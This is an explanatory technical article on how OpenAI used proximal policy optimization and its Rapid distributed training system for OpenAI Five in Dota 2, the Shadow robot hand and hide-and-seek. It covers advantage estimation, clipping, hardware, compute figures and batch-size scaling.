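# OpenAI's large-scale PPO projects (Dota 2, the robot hand and hide-and-seek) and their influence on human-feedback training

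## The three projects and the algorithm they shared

Between 2017 and 2019 the AI company OpenAI ran three large projects in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. One project produced OpenAI Five, a team of programs that played the video game Dota 2. Another trained a robot hand to turn a block and later to handle a Rubik's cube, and a third trained simulated characters to play hide-and-seek. The tasks have little in common, but OpenAI used the same algorithm for all of them, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and ran it on Rapid, its internal system for spreading training over many machines. OpenAI also chose PPO for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which it used to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. In RLHF, the reward comes from a model trained on human judgements.

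### The tasks

Dota 2, released by Valve in 2013, is a game between two teams of five players. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the opposing base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes what makes the game hard for a program. A match lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames per second. OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or roughly 20,000 times a game, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and has to infer the rest. Depending on the hero, 8,000 to 80,000 actions were available at an average step, and the program received about 16,000 values describing the state of the game, taken from the game software instead of the screen. OpenAI simplified the game by limiting its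 agents to 17 of the 117 heroes, excluding a few items, and using hand-written rules to choose purchases.

The robot was a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial five-fingered hand with 24 degrees of freedom. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) placed a block on its palm and set a target orientation. Each time the hand turned the block to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, it received a new target, until it dropped the block. The program controlling the hand issued about 12 commands a second and was trained entirely in simulation.

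In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) kept the hand and replaced the block with a Rubik's cube. Existing software, the Kociemba solver, worked out the moves, so the trained program only had to learn to control the hand. The hand had to carry out the moves one at a time, either rotating the top face by 90 degrees or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top.

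For hide-and-seek, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, built a simulated arena with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab an object, or lock it in place so that only their own team could unlock it. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40% of them. After that, every hider earned +1 at each step if no seeker could see any hider and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. An agent lost 10 points for leaving the play area. The agents earned nothing for using the boxes or ramps themselves, so they had no reason to touch them except to win.

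### Timeline

The Dota 2 work began with the simpler one-against-one version of the game. OpenAI's first agent, in March 2017, defeated scripted bots but became confused against people, according to the company's announcement of OpenAI Five (OpenAI, 2018). Five OpenAI researchers published PPO that July. On August 11, the one-against-one bot beat the professional player Dendi on stage at The International, the game's annual championship. OpenAI announced the win in a post titled *Dota 2* (2017).

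By June 2018, OpenAI Five was beating amateur teams at a restricted version of the full game. The training run behind its later matches started on June 30, 2018 and ended on April 22, 2019. During that run, OpenAI Five lost two games to professionals at The International in August 2018 and beat OG, the reigning world champions, on April 13, 2019. The block-turning results date from 2018. The hide-and-seek paper followed in September 2019 and the Rubik's cube paper in October. OpenAI released the Dota 2 paper on December 13, 2019, eight months after it retired OpenAI Five from competition.

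### Policies, rewards and advantages

A policy is a function that turns what an agent observes into probabilities over its actions. In all three projects it was a neural network with a memory of earlier steps. The final Dota 2 network had about 159 million parameters, and the standard hide-and-seek network had 1.6 million. Running a policy in the game or the simulator produces a rollout, a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards. Training changes the parameters so that the agent collects more reward in later rollouts.

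Most consequences of an action arrive late, and a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, settles how much late rewards count. The quantity to maximize from step *t* onward is the return:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

OpenAI explained its choice of γ in terms of half-lives. In Dota 2, with about 7.5 decisions a second, γ = 0.998 halves the weight of a reward for every 46 seconds of delay, and γ = 0.9997 halves it every five minutes. The longest half-life in the original PPO experiments was half a second.

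The return is a poor measure of any single action. A team that is far ahead will usually win whatever one hero does next, so crediting every move with the victory would reinforce bad moves as well as good ones. To correct for this, a second output or a separate network, called the value network, predicts the return from the current state. This prediction is written V(s). An action's advantage is the average return that follows it minus V(s). It is positive when the action is better than the policy's usual behaviour in that state and negative when it is worse. In Dota 2, the policy and the value prediction shared most of one network. The robot-hand and hide-and-seek projects used separate networks and gave the value network information that the policy could not see, which they could do because the value network is not needed after training.

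Nobody knows the true advantage, so the algorithm has to estimate it from rollouts. All three projects used generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, had developed at Berkeley. Its building block is the prediction error of a single step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

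Suppose the value network predicts 2.0, the agent acts and receives a reward of 0.1, and the prediction for the next state is 2.4. With γ = 0.998 the error is 0.1 + 2.395 − 2.0, or about 0.5, so the action seems to have improved matters. This estimate contains little noise but inherits every mistake of the value network. One could instead add up all the discounted rewards to the end of the game and subtract V(s_t). That estimate introduces no bias of its own when the value network is wrong, but it absorbs the luck of thousands of later steps. GAE combines the two through a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

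$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The sum equals a weighted average of estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. Setting λ = 0 leaves only the one-step error, and λ = 1 gives the full sum of rewards minus the prediction. OpenAI used λ = 0.95 for both Dota 2 and the robot hand's block task, so the weights extend over roughly 1/(1 − λ) = 20 steps, which is less than three seconds of Dota 2. An action whose benefit appears minutes later therefore gets credit almost entirely through the value network's predictions, so long-range play depends on their accuracy.

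### The clipped objective

The simplest policy-gradient method raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, then discards the data and collects more. Reusing each batch for several updates would reduce the amount of data needed. However, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) observed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that this often leads to destructively large changes, because after the first few updates the policy is no longer the one that generated the data. An earlier method, trust region policy optimization, explicitly limited the size of each change, but it was complicated and did not work with networks that share parameters between policy and value prediction, a design OpenAI later used for Dota 2.

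PPO gets a similar effect by altering the quantity that training maximizes. Let ρ be the probability of the recorded action under the policy now in training, divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. The clipped objective is then

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

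where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε by the nearest end of that range. The usual clip range, ε = 0.2, allows ratios between 0.8 and 1.2. OpenAI used it for both Dota 2 and the block.

This example uses fresh data, which the current policy has just produced, so every ratio starts at exactly 1. A good action has an advantage of +2 and an old probability of 0.10, while a bad action has an advantage of −1 and an old probability of 0.50. The table shows each action as its probability changes during the updates.

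| Action | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect on the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Raises the probability |
| Good | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| Good | 0.07 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Raises the probability |
| Bad | 0.50 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | Lowers the probability |
| Bad | 0.30 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
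| Bad | 0.65 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the probability |

Once the good action's probability passes 0.12, its term stays at 2.4, so raising the probability further gains nothing. Lowering the bad action's probability below 0.40 also gains nothing. Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved a probability the wrong way, as in the third and sixth rows. Clipping alone would make those terms flat too, so they would not correct the mistake. The minimum is the unclipped term, which still pushes the probability back.

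Clipping removes the incentive to move a probability ratio outside the clipping range, but it doesn't strictly limit the ratio. All action probabilities depend on the same parameters, so updates from other samples can still push a ratio well past 1.2. Clipping has no effect on the first update with fresh data, because every ratio is 1.

In each round of PPO, the policy acts in many copies of the environment for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm then computes advantages with GAE, and an optimizer makes several passes over the data in small batches before the new policy replaces the old one. The same optimization fits the value network to the observed returns and usually includes a small bonus for varied choices, so that the agent keeps exploring.

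The evidence for PPO in 2017 came from small problems. Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version with a clipping parameter of 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version that instead penalized the distance between old and new policies averaged 0.74, and the version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. The policy networks had two layers of 64 units and trained for a million steps per task. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the best average score over all of training in 30, but a rival method, ACER, won 28 games to PPO's 19 on performance at the end of training. These results were respectable for a simple method, but they did not show whether PPO could learn a game of 20,000 decisions.

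### Measuring skill and computation

OpenAI tracked progress in Dota 2 with TrueSkill, a rating computed from game results that *More on Dota 2* (2017) likened to the Elo rating in chess. TrueSkill estimates each player's skill and revises the estimate after every game, by more when the result was unexpected. Berner and colleagues set the scale so that an agent playing at random rates 0. A gap of about 8.3 points means the stronger side wins 80% of games, and twice that gap implies about 95%. Their hand-written bot, which could defeat beginners but not amateurs, rated around 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG rated 254. They rated a new version by having it play 750 games against reference agents of similar strength.

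Equal gaps in rating mean equal odds of winning anywhere on the scale, and early points are easier to gain because bad opponents are easy to beat. The published curve also understates the skill of older versions of OpenAI Five, because Berner and colleagues rated every version on the final edition of the game, which the older ones had never trained on. Ratings for the one-against-one bot are on a separate scale and can't be compared with those for the full game. Its best version rated 90 and was beating professionals, while the hand-written bot rated 105 in the full game.

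Computation is measured here in petaflop/s-days. OpenAI (2018) defined this unit, in an essay on the growth of AI training runs, as 10<sup>15</sup> neural-network operations per second for one day, or about 10<sup>20</sup> operations in total. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) estimates that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, took about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 by the time it played OG. That figure counts only the processors that updated the network, which made up about 30% of the cost. Most of the rest went to playing the games and choosing the actions.

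### What OpenAI expected

In a post after the OG match, OpenAI wrote that it had picked Dota 2 because it wanted a problem it thought existing algorithms couldn't solve, which would force it to build better tools. It had expected to need "sophisticated algorithmic ideas, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning", in which one policy sets intermediate goals and another learns to reach them, so that neither has to plan as far ahead. In its June 2018 announcement, OpenAI wrote that researchers, including its own, had generally believed that tasks with long time horizons would require such ideas.

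The team's view had begun to shift by the summer of 2017. Jonathan Raiman, a team member, recalled in Synced (2018) that after the one-against-one bot's success, colleagues started to say the full game might be possible with enough computers running the same algorithm. The team had chosen PPO early. Berner and colleagues mention in a footnote that they considered other policy-gradient methods, Q-learning (which learns the value of each action and picks the best) and evolutionary strategies (which mutate the parameters and keep what works), and that PPO was the first to show initial learning progress. They published no comparison, and they acknowledge that they settled many details of the system for historical reasons or after preliminary trials. The project is good evidence that PPO was sufficient for Dota 2, but it is unknown whether another algorithm would have done as well with the same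 resources.

In the 2019 post, OpenAI concluded that the fundamental improvement it had needed was scale, and that most of the research effort had gone into achieving and using it.

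## The Rapid system and how it divided the work among machines

On a single computer, PPO alternates between collecting data and updating the network. Rapid did both at once on different machines, so neither had to wait for the other. In the final Dota 2 system, rollout machines ran the game on ordinary processors (CPUs). A pool of graphics processors (GPUs), which are much faster at neural-network arithmetic, ran the policy to choose actions. OpenAI called these forward-pass GPUs, because running a network from input to output is called a forward pass. A second pool, the optimizer GPUs, computed the updates, and a central database called the controller stored the network's parameters.

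### The path of one segment through the Dota 2 system

Dota 2 has a scripting interface that gives bots the information their team can see and accepts commands for that team's heroes. Berner and colleagues describe how OpenAI connected this interface to Rapid through a small server program inside the running game, which let another machine send an action over the network and receive the next observation. OpenAI packed the game and the server into a Docker image, a self-contained bundle that runs the same way on any computer, and could then run many separate games on each rollout machine. Reading the game state through the scripting interface was slow, so OpenAI worked with Valve to add a method that fetched everything at once.

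Every fourth frame, the rollout machine sent an observation to a forward-pass GPU. The GPU combined it with observations from other games, ran the policy on about 60 of them together and drew an action for each from the resulting probabilities. While the GPU processed the observation from step *T*, the game continued to step *T* + 1, where it carried out the chosen action. This kept both the rollout machine and the GPU busy but slowed the agent's reactions. OpenAI Five responded to a new event after 5 to 8 frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds.

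After every 256 decisions, or about 34 seconds of play, the rollout machine sent its record to an optimizer GPU and continued the same game. OpenAI could cut games into short segments because GAE estimates each advantage from only about the next 20 decisions, so a cut every 256 decisions distorts few of the estimates. If the rollout machines had sent only finished games, the optimizers would have received data that was hours old.

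Each segment consisted of 16 samples, and each sample of 16 consecutive decisions. The decisions had to stay in order because the policy had a memory, and training traced errors back through up to 16 earlier steps. The optimizer GPU kept incoming samples in a buffer with room for 4,096. For each update it drew 120 of them at random and computed a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to improve the PPO objective.

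All the optimizer GPUs then averaged their gradients and applied the same update, so their copies of the network stayed identical. Each update drew on 61,440 samples, or 983,040 decision steps, with 512 GPUs, and on about three million steps at the peak of 1,536 GPUs. After every 32 updates, the optimizers published the parameters to the controller as a new version. The forward-pass GPUs checked the controller frequently and loaded the latest version, even in the middle of a game. The controller also recorded the state of the whole run so OpenAI could stop and restart training.

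After a version was published, the data it generated took one to two minutes to arrive. Meanwhile, the optimizers kept working on data from earlier versions. Berner and colleagues compared this arrangement on a small scale with a synchronous system, which used only data from the current version and used each sample at most once. The two systems learned about equally well per version, but the asynchronous one reached a TrueSkill of 150 nearly three times sooner. The delay still had to be short, because data that lags by more than a few versions slows learning.

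### Half-speed games and separate GPUs

Dota 2 takes a lot of computation to simulate. OpenAI said in its June 2018 announcement that one frame of game logic took milliseconds to compute, compared with nanoseconds for a chess or Go engine. The project therefore needed as much play as possible from each CPU, and OpenAI got slightly more by running the games at about half their normal speed. Each game then produced 3.75 decisions a second instead of 7.5, but a machine could run slightly more than twice as many games at once.

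Running the games at half speed also meant that a segment took about 68 seconds to fill instead of 34, so the data was older when it reached the optimizers. But each exchange with a forward-pass GPU could take 0.27 seconds instead of 0.13 before it delayed the game, and the samples were more varied because they came from twice as many games. OpenAI reported after the OG match that OpenAI Five had averaged 250 years of play per day, which at half speed requires about 180,000 games running at any moment.

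OpenAI added the separate forward-pass GPUs after June 2018. In the June design, each rollout machine ran both the game and the policy. The network's parameters then took up 58 megabytes, which is about 15 million parameters at four bytes each, while the network that OpenAI trained from late August 2018 had 157 million. This growth is a likely reason for the change, but the reason is undocumented, and Berner and colleagues published no comparison of the two designs. A CPU that is already running a game is poorly suited to running the larger network as well. A GPU can run it efficiently, but only in batches. It has to read all the parameters from memory even to process a single observation, so processing 60 together takes little more time than processing one. To collect 60 observations at once, a GPU has to serve many games, which is easier when it belongs to a shared pool.

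### The hardware in each project

The table shows the hardware used to train the policies. It includes Rerun, a second Dota 2 agent that OpenAI trained from scratch in 2019 using the final version of the game and the code.

| Training run | Optimizer GPUs | Separate GPUs for choosing actions | CPU cores for the game or simulation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, early June 2018 | 256 | None | 128,000 | OpenAI |
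| OpenAI Five, June 2018 to April 2019 | 480 to 1,536 | 500 to 1,440 | 80,000 to 172,800 | Berner and colleagues |
| Rerun, 2019 | 512 | 512 | 51,200 | Berner and colleagues |
| Block, 2018 | 8 | None | 6,144 (384 machines with 16 each) | Andrychowicz and colleagues |
| Block, 2019 | 32 | None | 12,800 (400 machines with 32 each) | Akkaya and colleagues |
| Rubik's cube, 2019 | 64 | None | 29,440 (920 machines with 32 each) | Akkaya and colleagues |
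| Hide-and-seek, 2019 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Baker and colleagues |

The ratio of CPU cores to optimizer GPUs varied widely. Rerun had 100 cores per optimizer GPU, as did OpenAI's small-scale Dota 2 experiments, which used 6,400 cores and 64 optimizer GPUs. The Rubik's cube project had 460 cores per optimizer GPU, and the first block project had 768. Part of the difference is that the CPUs in the robot projects ran the policy as well as the simulation. The early Dota 2 system, which also ran the policy on its rollout machines, had 500 cores per GPU. Network size also matters, because an optimizer GPU processes samples faster when the network is small and so needs more simulation to supply them.

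The size of the hide-and-seek system is unknown, but its output gives some idea of the scale. Baker and colleagues report that their standard run simulated 31.7 billion steps in 34 hours, or about 260,000 a second, before the hiders learned to keep the ramps away from the seekers. In Dota 2, Rerun took 42 days to produce its first 54,000 versions, or about 2.1 seconds per update, so its optimizers processed roughly 470,000 steps a second. However, the hide-and-seek simulation is far simpler than Dota 2, so these rates can't be used to estimate the number of machines.

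The projects also differed in how much experience they collected. The first block project collected about 100 years of simulated experience in 50 hours, according to OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018). The Rubik's cube project collected about 13,000 years over several months, and OpenAI Five collected about 45,000 years over ten months.

### Costs and published compute figures

Berner and colleagues divide the cost of training OpenAI Five as follows:

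| Part of the system | Approximate share of spending |
|---|---|
| Optimizer GPUs | 30% |
| Forward-pass GPUs | 30% |
| CPUs running the games | 30% |
| Controllers, machines that measured TrueSkill, CPUs inside the GPU machines and other overhead | 10% |

The published figure of 770 petaflop/s-days covers only the first row because Berner and colleagues followed the method of OpenAI's earlier essay on training runs, so that readers could compare the projects. For each stretch of training between major changes, they multiplied the number of updates by the number of optimizer GPUs and by the operations each GPU performed per update, then added the results. They counted operations with a profiling tool in TensorFlow, the software that ran the network, and the count included some work that training did not need, such as logging.

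This method makes OpenAI Five's compute look smaller relative to AlexNet's, because AlexNet learned from a fixed collection of pictures and didn't have to play games. Dividing 770 by 0.3 does not correct the figure, because the shares are in dollars and a dollar buys far fewer operations on a CPU than on a GPU. The figure also leaves out preliminary experiments, failed attempts and any training before OpenAI last restarted from scratch. Berner and colleagues advise taking it "with a large grain of salt" because of the restarts. That caveat does not apply to Rerun, which used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days.

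### How the other projects reused the code

Rapid could train an agent on any task that used Gym, OpenAI's standard interface between a learning program and its environment. A Gym environment accepts an action and returns the next observation, whether the environment is a game or a simulated hand. OpenAI had already used Rapid for research on competitive self-play, and the Dota 2 team gave the game the same interface. Rapid could also run on different companies' cloud computers, including Google's and Microsoft's.

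For the block task, Andrychowicz and colleagues used the Dota 2 implementation of PPO "without any modifications". They supplied their own simulation, network and settings, and reported that PPO needed little tuning. Their result is the best evidence that Rapid was a general system, since turning a block has almost nothing in common with playing Dota 2. It is weaker evidence that the Dota 2 settings were good for other tasks, because the team chose different ones. OpenAI wrote in its hide-and-seek announcement that the project used the same training infrastructure and algorithms as OpenAI Five and the robot hand.

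The block project and Dota 2 used the same code in 2018, but the block project's system looks simpler than the one in the final Dota 2 paper. It had only two kinds of machine besides the databases that connected them. Each of the 384 worker machines downloaded the latest parameters, ran both the simulation and the policy on its CPUs, and returned complete episodes. OpenAI's June 2018 description of the Dota 2 system is very similar, so most of the difference probably comes from changes the Dota 2 team made later. The simpler design suited the block task because the policy was small enough for the workers to run without GPUs. Its memory layer had 512 units, compared with 4,096 in the final Dota 2 network.

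The workers and the single optimizer machine exchanged data and parameters through several servers running Redis, a fast in-memory database. Each of the machine's eight GPUs had its own Redis server, and workers connected to one at random to spread the traffic. Three threads running at the same time served each GPU. The first pulled new episodes from Redis into a buffer, the second copied batches from the buffer to the GPU, and the third computed the gradient. This way, the next batch could be ready when the GPU finished the current one. The eight GPUs then averaged their gradients and sent the updated parameters back to Redis. In the final Dota 2 system, Redis served as the controller, and the optimizers kept incoming game data in their own buffers.

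Central storage made the system easy to extend. For the Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues added automatic domain randomization (ADR), a method that widens the range of simulations as the policy improves. They stored its settings and test results in Redis alongside the parameters and training data. Some workers tested the policy at the edges of the current range, and a separate program used their results to adjust the range. The optimizer did not depend on this process, but it also trained on the data from the tests.

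The hide-and-seek project also moved some of the calculation to its CPU machines, which ran the policy and computed the advantages before sending off the data. Baker and colleagues cut play into windows of 160 steps and divided these into 10-step chunks for training.

### Finding the bottleneck

Because Rapid's pools of machines worked independently, a shortage in one of them did not halt training. If the rollout machines fell behind, the optimizers simply drew the same samples from their buffers again. The number of updates per second could look normal while the quality of the data declined. Berner and colleagues therefore monitored sample reuse, the rate at which the optimizers consumed samples divided by the rate at which new ones arrived:

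$$\text{sample reuse} = \frac{\text{samples per update} \times \text{updates per second}}{\text{new samples per second}}$$

In Rerun, the optimizers consumed 61,440 samples every 2.1 seconds, or about 29,000 a second. If a fifth of the rollout machines had failed, the supply would have fallen from 29,000 to about 23,000 samples a second, and sample reuse would have risen from 1 to 1.25. During the ten-month OpenAI Five run, sample reuse varied between 0.8 and 2.7 as the relative speeds of the pools changed. It rises above 1 when new games are in short supply and falls below 1 when the optimizers are slower and some games go unused.

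High sample reuse can result from a bottleneck in either the CPUs or the forward-pass GPUs. A Dota 2 game stops if its next action has not arrived, so overloaded forward-pass GPUs also reduce the supply of samples. The speed of individual games helps distinguish the two causes. If each game makes fewer than about 3.75 decisions a second while its CPU is partly idle, it is probably waiting for the GPU or the network. If the games are running at their usual speed, there are too few of them.

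The main risk for the optimizers is slow gradient averaging, since no GPU can start the next update until the average is ready. OpenAI first averaged gradients with MPI, a long-established standard for communication between processors. It then switched to NCCL2, Nvidia's library for the same purpose, and added its own code so that computing and data transfer could overlap. In June 2018, most of the averaging time overlapped with computation and so added no delay. The final network was about 11 times as large, so the GPUs had far more data to exchange in each update. When averaging becomes the bottleneck, adding GPUs makes updates take longer, even though each GPU still processes 120 samples.

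Each optimizer GPU could fit at most 120 samples in memory. OpenAI could therefore enlarge the batch only by adding optimizer GPUs, and it had to add forward-pass GPUs and game CPUs in proportion to keep sample reuse near 1. Doubling the batch roughly doubled the cost of running the system.

Delays in moving samples and parameters between machines increase staleness, the number of versions between the policy that produced a sample and the one being trained. A slow parameter download can raise staleness even when every processor is busy and sample reuse is exactly 1, so staleness must be measured separately.

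OpenAI used standard monitoring software to plot these quantities and collect error reports. A dedicated group of machines also played the newest agent against older ones, producing ratings about once every two hours. These ratings could reveal faults even when every machine was running normally, such as a bug that gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25. The code that beat amateur teams in June 2018 still contained that bug, along with others that caused rare crashes. OpenAI saw how much the bugs had held back learning only after it fixed them and compared the training curves.

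## Choosing the batch size and what more compute bought

A batch is the set of samples from which the optimizers compute one update. OpenAI could enlarge its Dota 2 batch only by adding machines, so choosing a batch size also meant deciding how much to spend. A larger batch makes each update more accurate, but beyond some size the extra accuracy is no longer worth the cost.

### The gradient noise scale

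The gradient from a single stretch of play is mostly noise. If a hero dies because an opponent happened to walk by, that sample pushes the policy away from whatever the hero was doing, even if it was sensible. Averaging over many samples cancels much of this noise and leaves the direction they have in common. With *B* independent samples, the variance of the average is 1/*B* of the variance of one sample.

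McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked with OpenAI's Dota team to find out how far this averaging is useful. They proposed a statistic called the gradient noise scale. Its simpler version is

$$B_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

Here *G* is the true gradient, the average over unlimited data, and |*G*| is its length. Σ is the covariance matrix of the single-sample gradients, and its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of their components. When the batch size equals the noise scale, the noise left in the averaged gradient is as large as the true gradient.

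If the optimizer always takes the best possible step, the expected progress per update for batch size *B* is a fraction 1/(1 + noise scale/*B*) of what a noiseless gradient would allow. If the noise scale is one million, a batch of 10,000 achieves about 1% of the maximum and a batch of 20,000 about 2%, so doubling the batch nearly halves the number of updates and uses almost no extra data in total. A batch of one million achieves 50%, and doubling it to two million raises this only to 67% while using twice the data per update.

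Over a whole training run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of updates *S* and the number of samples *E* needed to reach a given skill:

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

*S*<sub>min</sub> is the fewest updates training could take with enormous batches, and *E*<sub>min</sub> is the fewest samples it could take with tiny ones. The critical batch size is *E*<sub>min</sub>/*S*<sub>min</sub>. A run at that size takes twice the minimum number of both updates and samples. The theory predicts that the critical batch size roughly equals the noise scale, which is useful because finding the critical size directly takes many full training runs.

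Measuring the noise scale takes almost no extra computation in a system like Rapid, because each GPU already computes a gradient from its own small batch before the GPUs average their results. Averaging reduces the noise but does not change the signal, so the size of each can be calculated from the squared lengths of the gradient before and after averaging.

McCandlish and colleagues obtained these values for games, counted in observations:

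| Task | Noise scale at the start | Noise scale averaged over the run | Critical batch size at the start | Critical batch size for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Atari games | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 20,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 400 to 8,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one | 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Dota 2, five against five | 100,000 | 24,000,000 | Not measured | Over 8,000,000 (estimate) |

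The noise scale rises during training because the gradient shrinks as the policy improves, while the noise stays about the same. A beginner can learn something from almost any game, but a strong player's remaining mistakes show up only in particular situations. McCandlish and colleagues suspected that the full game has a higher noise scale than the one-against-one version because its situations are more varied.

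These numbers are rough guides. In the one-against-one game, the average noise scale was a tenth of the critical batch size. The 8 million for the full game is the batch size the Dota team was using. McCandlish and colleagues took it as a lower bound because it was impractical to do the runs needed to measure the true value. The noise scale also depends on the learning rate (the size of the optimizer's steps), and a rate that is too low inflates it.

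### The batch experiment in Dota 2

Berner and colleagues tested batch size directly by training agents from scratch and comparing how many versions each needed to reach a given TrueSkill *T*:

$$\text{speedup}(T) = \frac{\text{versions the baseline needed to reach } T}{\text{versions the experiment needed to reach } T}$$

The baseline used 64 optimizer GPUs and a batch of about 123,000 time steps. The largest batch was 983,000 time steps, the size OpenAI used for Rerun. OpenAI enlarged the rest of the system in proportion to the batch, which kept sample reuse near 1.

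At a TrueSkill of 175, the speedup from the eightfold batch was about 2.5, so if the baseline needed 100 versions to reach that skill, the larger run needed about 40. Each of those versions used eight times as many samples, so the larger run used 8/2.5 = 3.2 times the data, and about 3.2 times the machine time, but it finished much sooner. Berner and colleagues estimated that Rerun, which took two months, would have taken five months with the smaller batch, and probably longer.

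The Dota 2 team had hoped for a linear speedup, in which eight times the hardware finishes training in an eighth of the time. The trade-off equation may explain why they fell short. A speedup of 2.5 between these two batch sizes implies a critical batch size of about 270,000 time steps. Rerun's batch was more than three times that size, already too large to use compute efficiently at this stage. Doubling it would have saved only about a tenth of the remaining time.

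The same equation gives a very different answer for later training. With a noise scale of 24 million observations, raising the batch size from 123,000 to 983,000 time steps should make training about seven times faster. (The exact figure depends on whether a time step, in which five heroes each make a decision, counts as one observation or five.) The measured speedup did grow with TrueSkill, as predicted, but the experiment covered only about a week of early training, and a TrueSkill of 175 is far below the 254 of the version that beat OG. So it is still unknown whether large batches gave a near-linear speedup for most of OpenAI Five's training.

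Berner and colleagues also lacked the resources to repeat every setting. They ran the baseline four times, found that the runs differed by about 2 TrueSkill points, and used that spread to estimate the uncertainty of the other results.

A more serious limitation is that they kept the learning rate fixed. A less noisy gradient permits a longer step, so training with a large batch at the small batch's learning rate takes shorter steps than it could. McCandlish and colleagues found that with Adam, the optimizer used for Dota 2, the best learning rate at first grows at least as fast as the square root of the batch size. By that rule, Rerun's learning rate should have been at least 2.8 times the baseline's.

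In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt instead of using a value network. When they doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more samples to reach the same score. When they raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, batches from 64 to 1,024 prompts learned about equally well per sample. Even with this adjustment, batches of 2,048 and 4,096 prompts learned less per sample.

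In Dota 2, three doublings of the batch size multiplied the data needed by 3.2, which is 47% more data per doubling. Part of that increase may therefore have come from the fixed learning rate instead of the batch size, although the tasks are too different to say how much.

### The robot hand and hide-and-seek

The block task came closer to a linear speedup. Andrychowicz and colleagues kept the batch size per GPU fixed, so the total batch grew with the number of GPUs, and they increased the CPU cores in proportion. They measured the speedup in hours rather than versions, so their results include any time lost to communication between machines.

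| Task and target | Increase in hardware and batch | Speedup | Machine time compared with the smaller system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2, TrueSkill of 175 | 8 times (64 to 512 optimizer GPUs) | 2.5 | 3.2 times |
| Block, 20 goals in a row | 8 times (1 to 8 optimizer GPUs) | 5.5 | 1.5 times |
| Block, 40 goals in a row | 2 times (8 to 16 optimizer GPUs) | 1.8 | 1.1 times |

Going beyond 16 GPUs gave diminishing returns. The results were probably better because the block project started from much smaller batches relative to its critical batch size, but the project published no noise scale to confirm this.

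Hide-and-seek training failed with small batches, which the trade-off equation does not predict. The standard batch held 64,000 chunks of ten steps each, or 640,000 steps. With it, the hiders needed 132.3 million games to learn to lock the ramps away from the seekers. Baker and colleagues found that a batch of 32,000 chunks required nearly the same number of games but more time, which is consistent with the equation. With 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, training never converged, although according to the equation those runs should have been slow but used data efficiently.

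The equation assumes a suitable step size for every batch. McCandlish and colleagues showed that a step more than twice the best size can make the policy worse on average, and that the best size shrinks as the gradient gets noisier. If the small-batch runs in hide-and-seek used the standard learning rate, their steps may have been too large. Baker and colleagues did not identify the cause.

A similar failure in language-model training did depend on the learning rate. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), runs with a batch size of 64 collapsed immediately under a constant learning rate, although earlier work had found constant rates stable with large batches. Raising the rate gradually at the start and then lowering it over the run prevented the collapse. A failed small-scale trial is therefore weak evidence that a task is too hard, unless the experimenters also tried other learning rates.

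### Eight times the compute between defeat and victory

OpenAI (2019) credited "8x more training compute" for OpenAI Five's improvement between its losses at The International in 2018 and its win over OG in 2019. OpenAI had earlier made progress by adding machines, but by August 2018 it was using most of the project's computing power to train a single agent, so the only way to use more was to train for longer. The agent's experience grew from about 10,000 years of play to 45,000, and the new version won 99.9% of its games against the old one.

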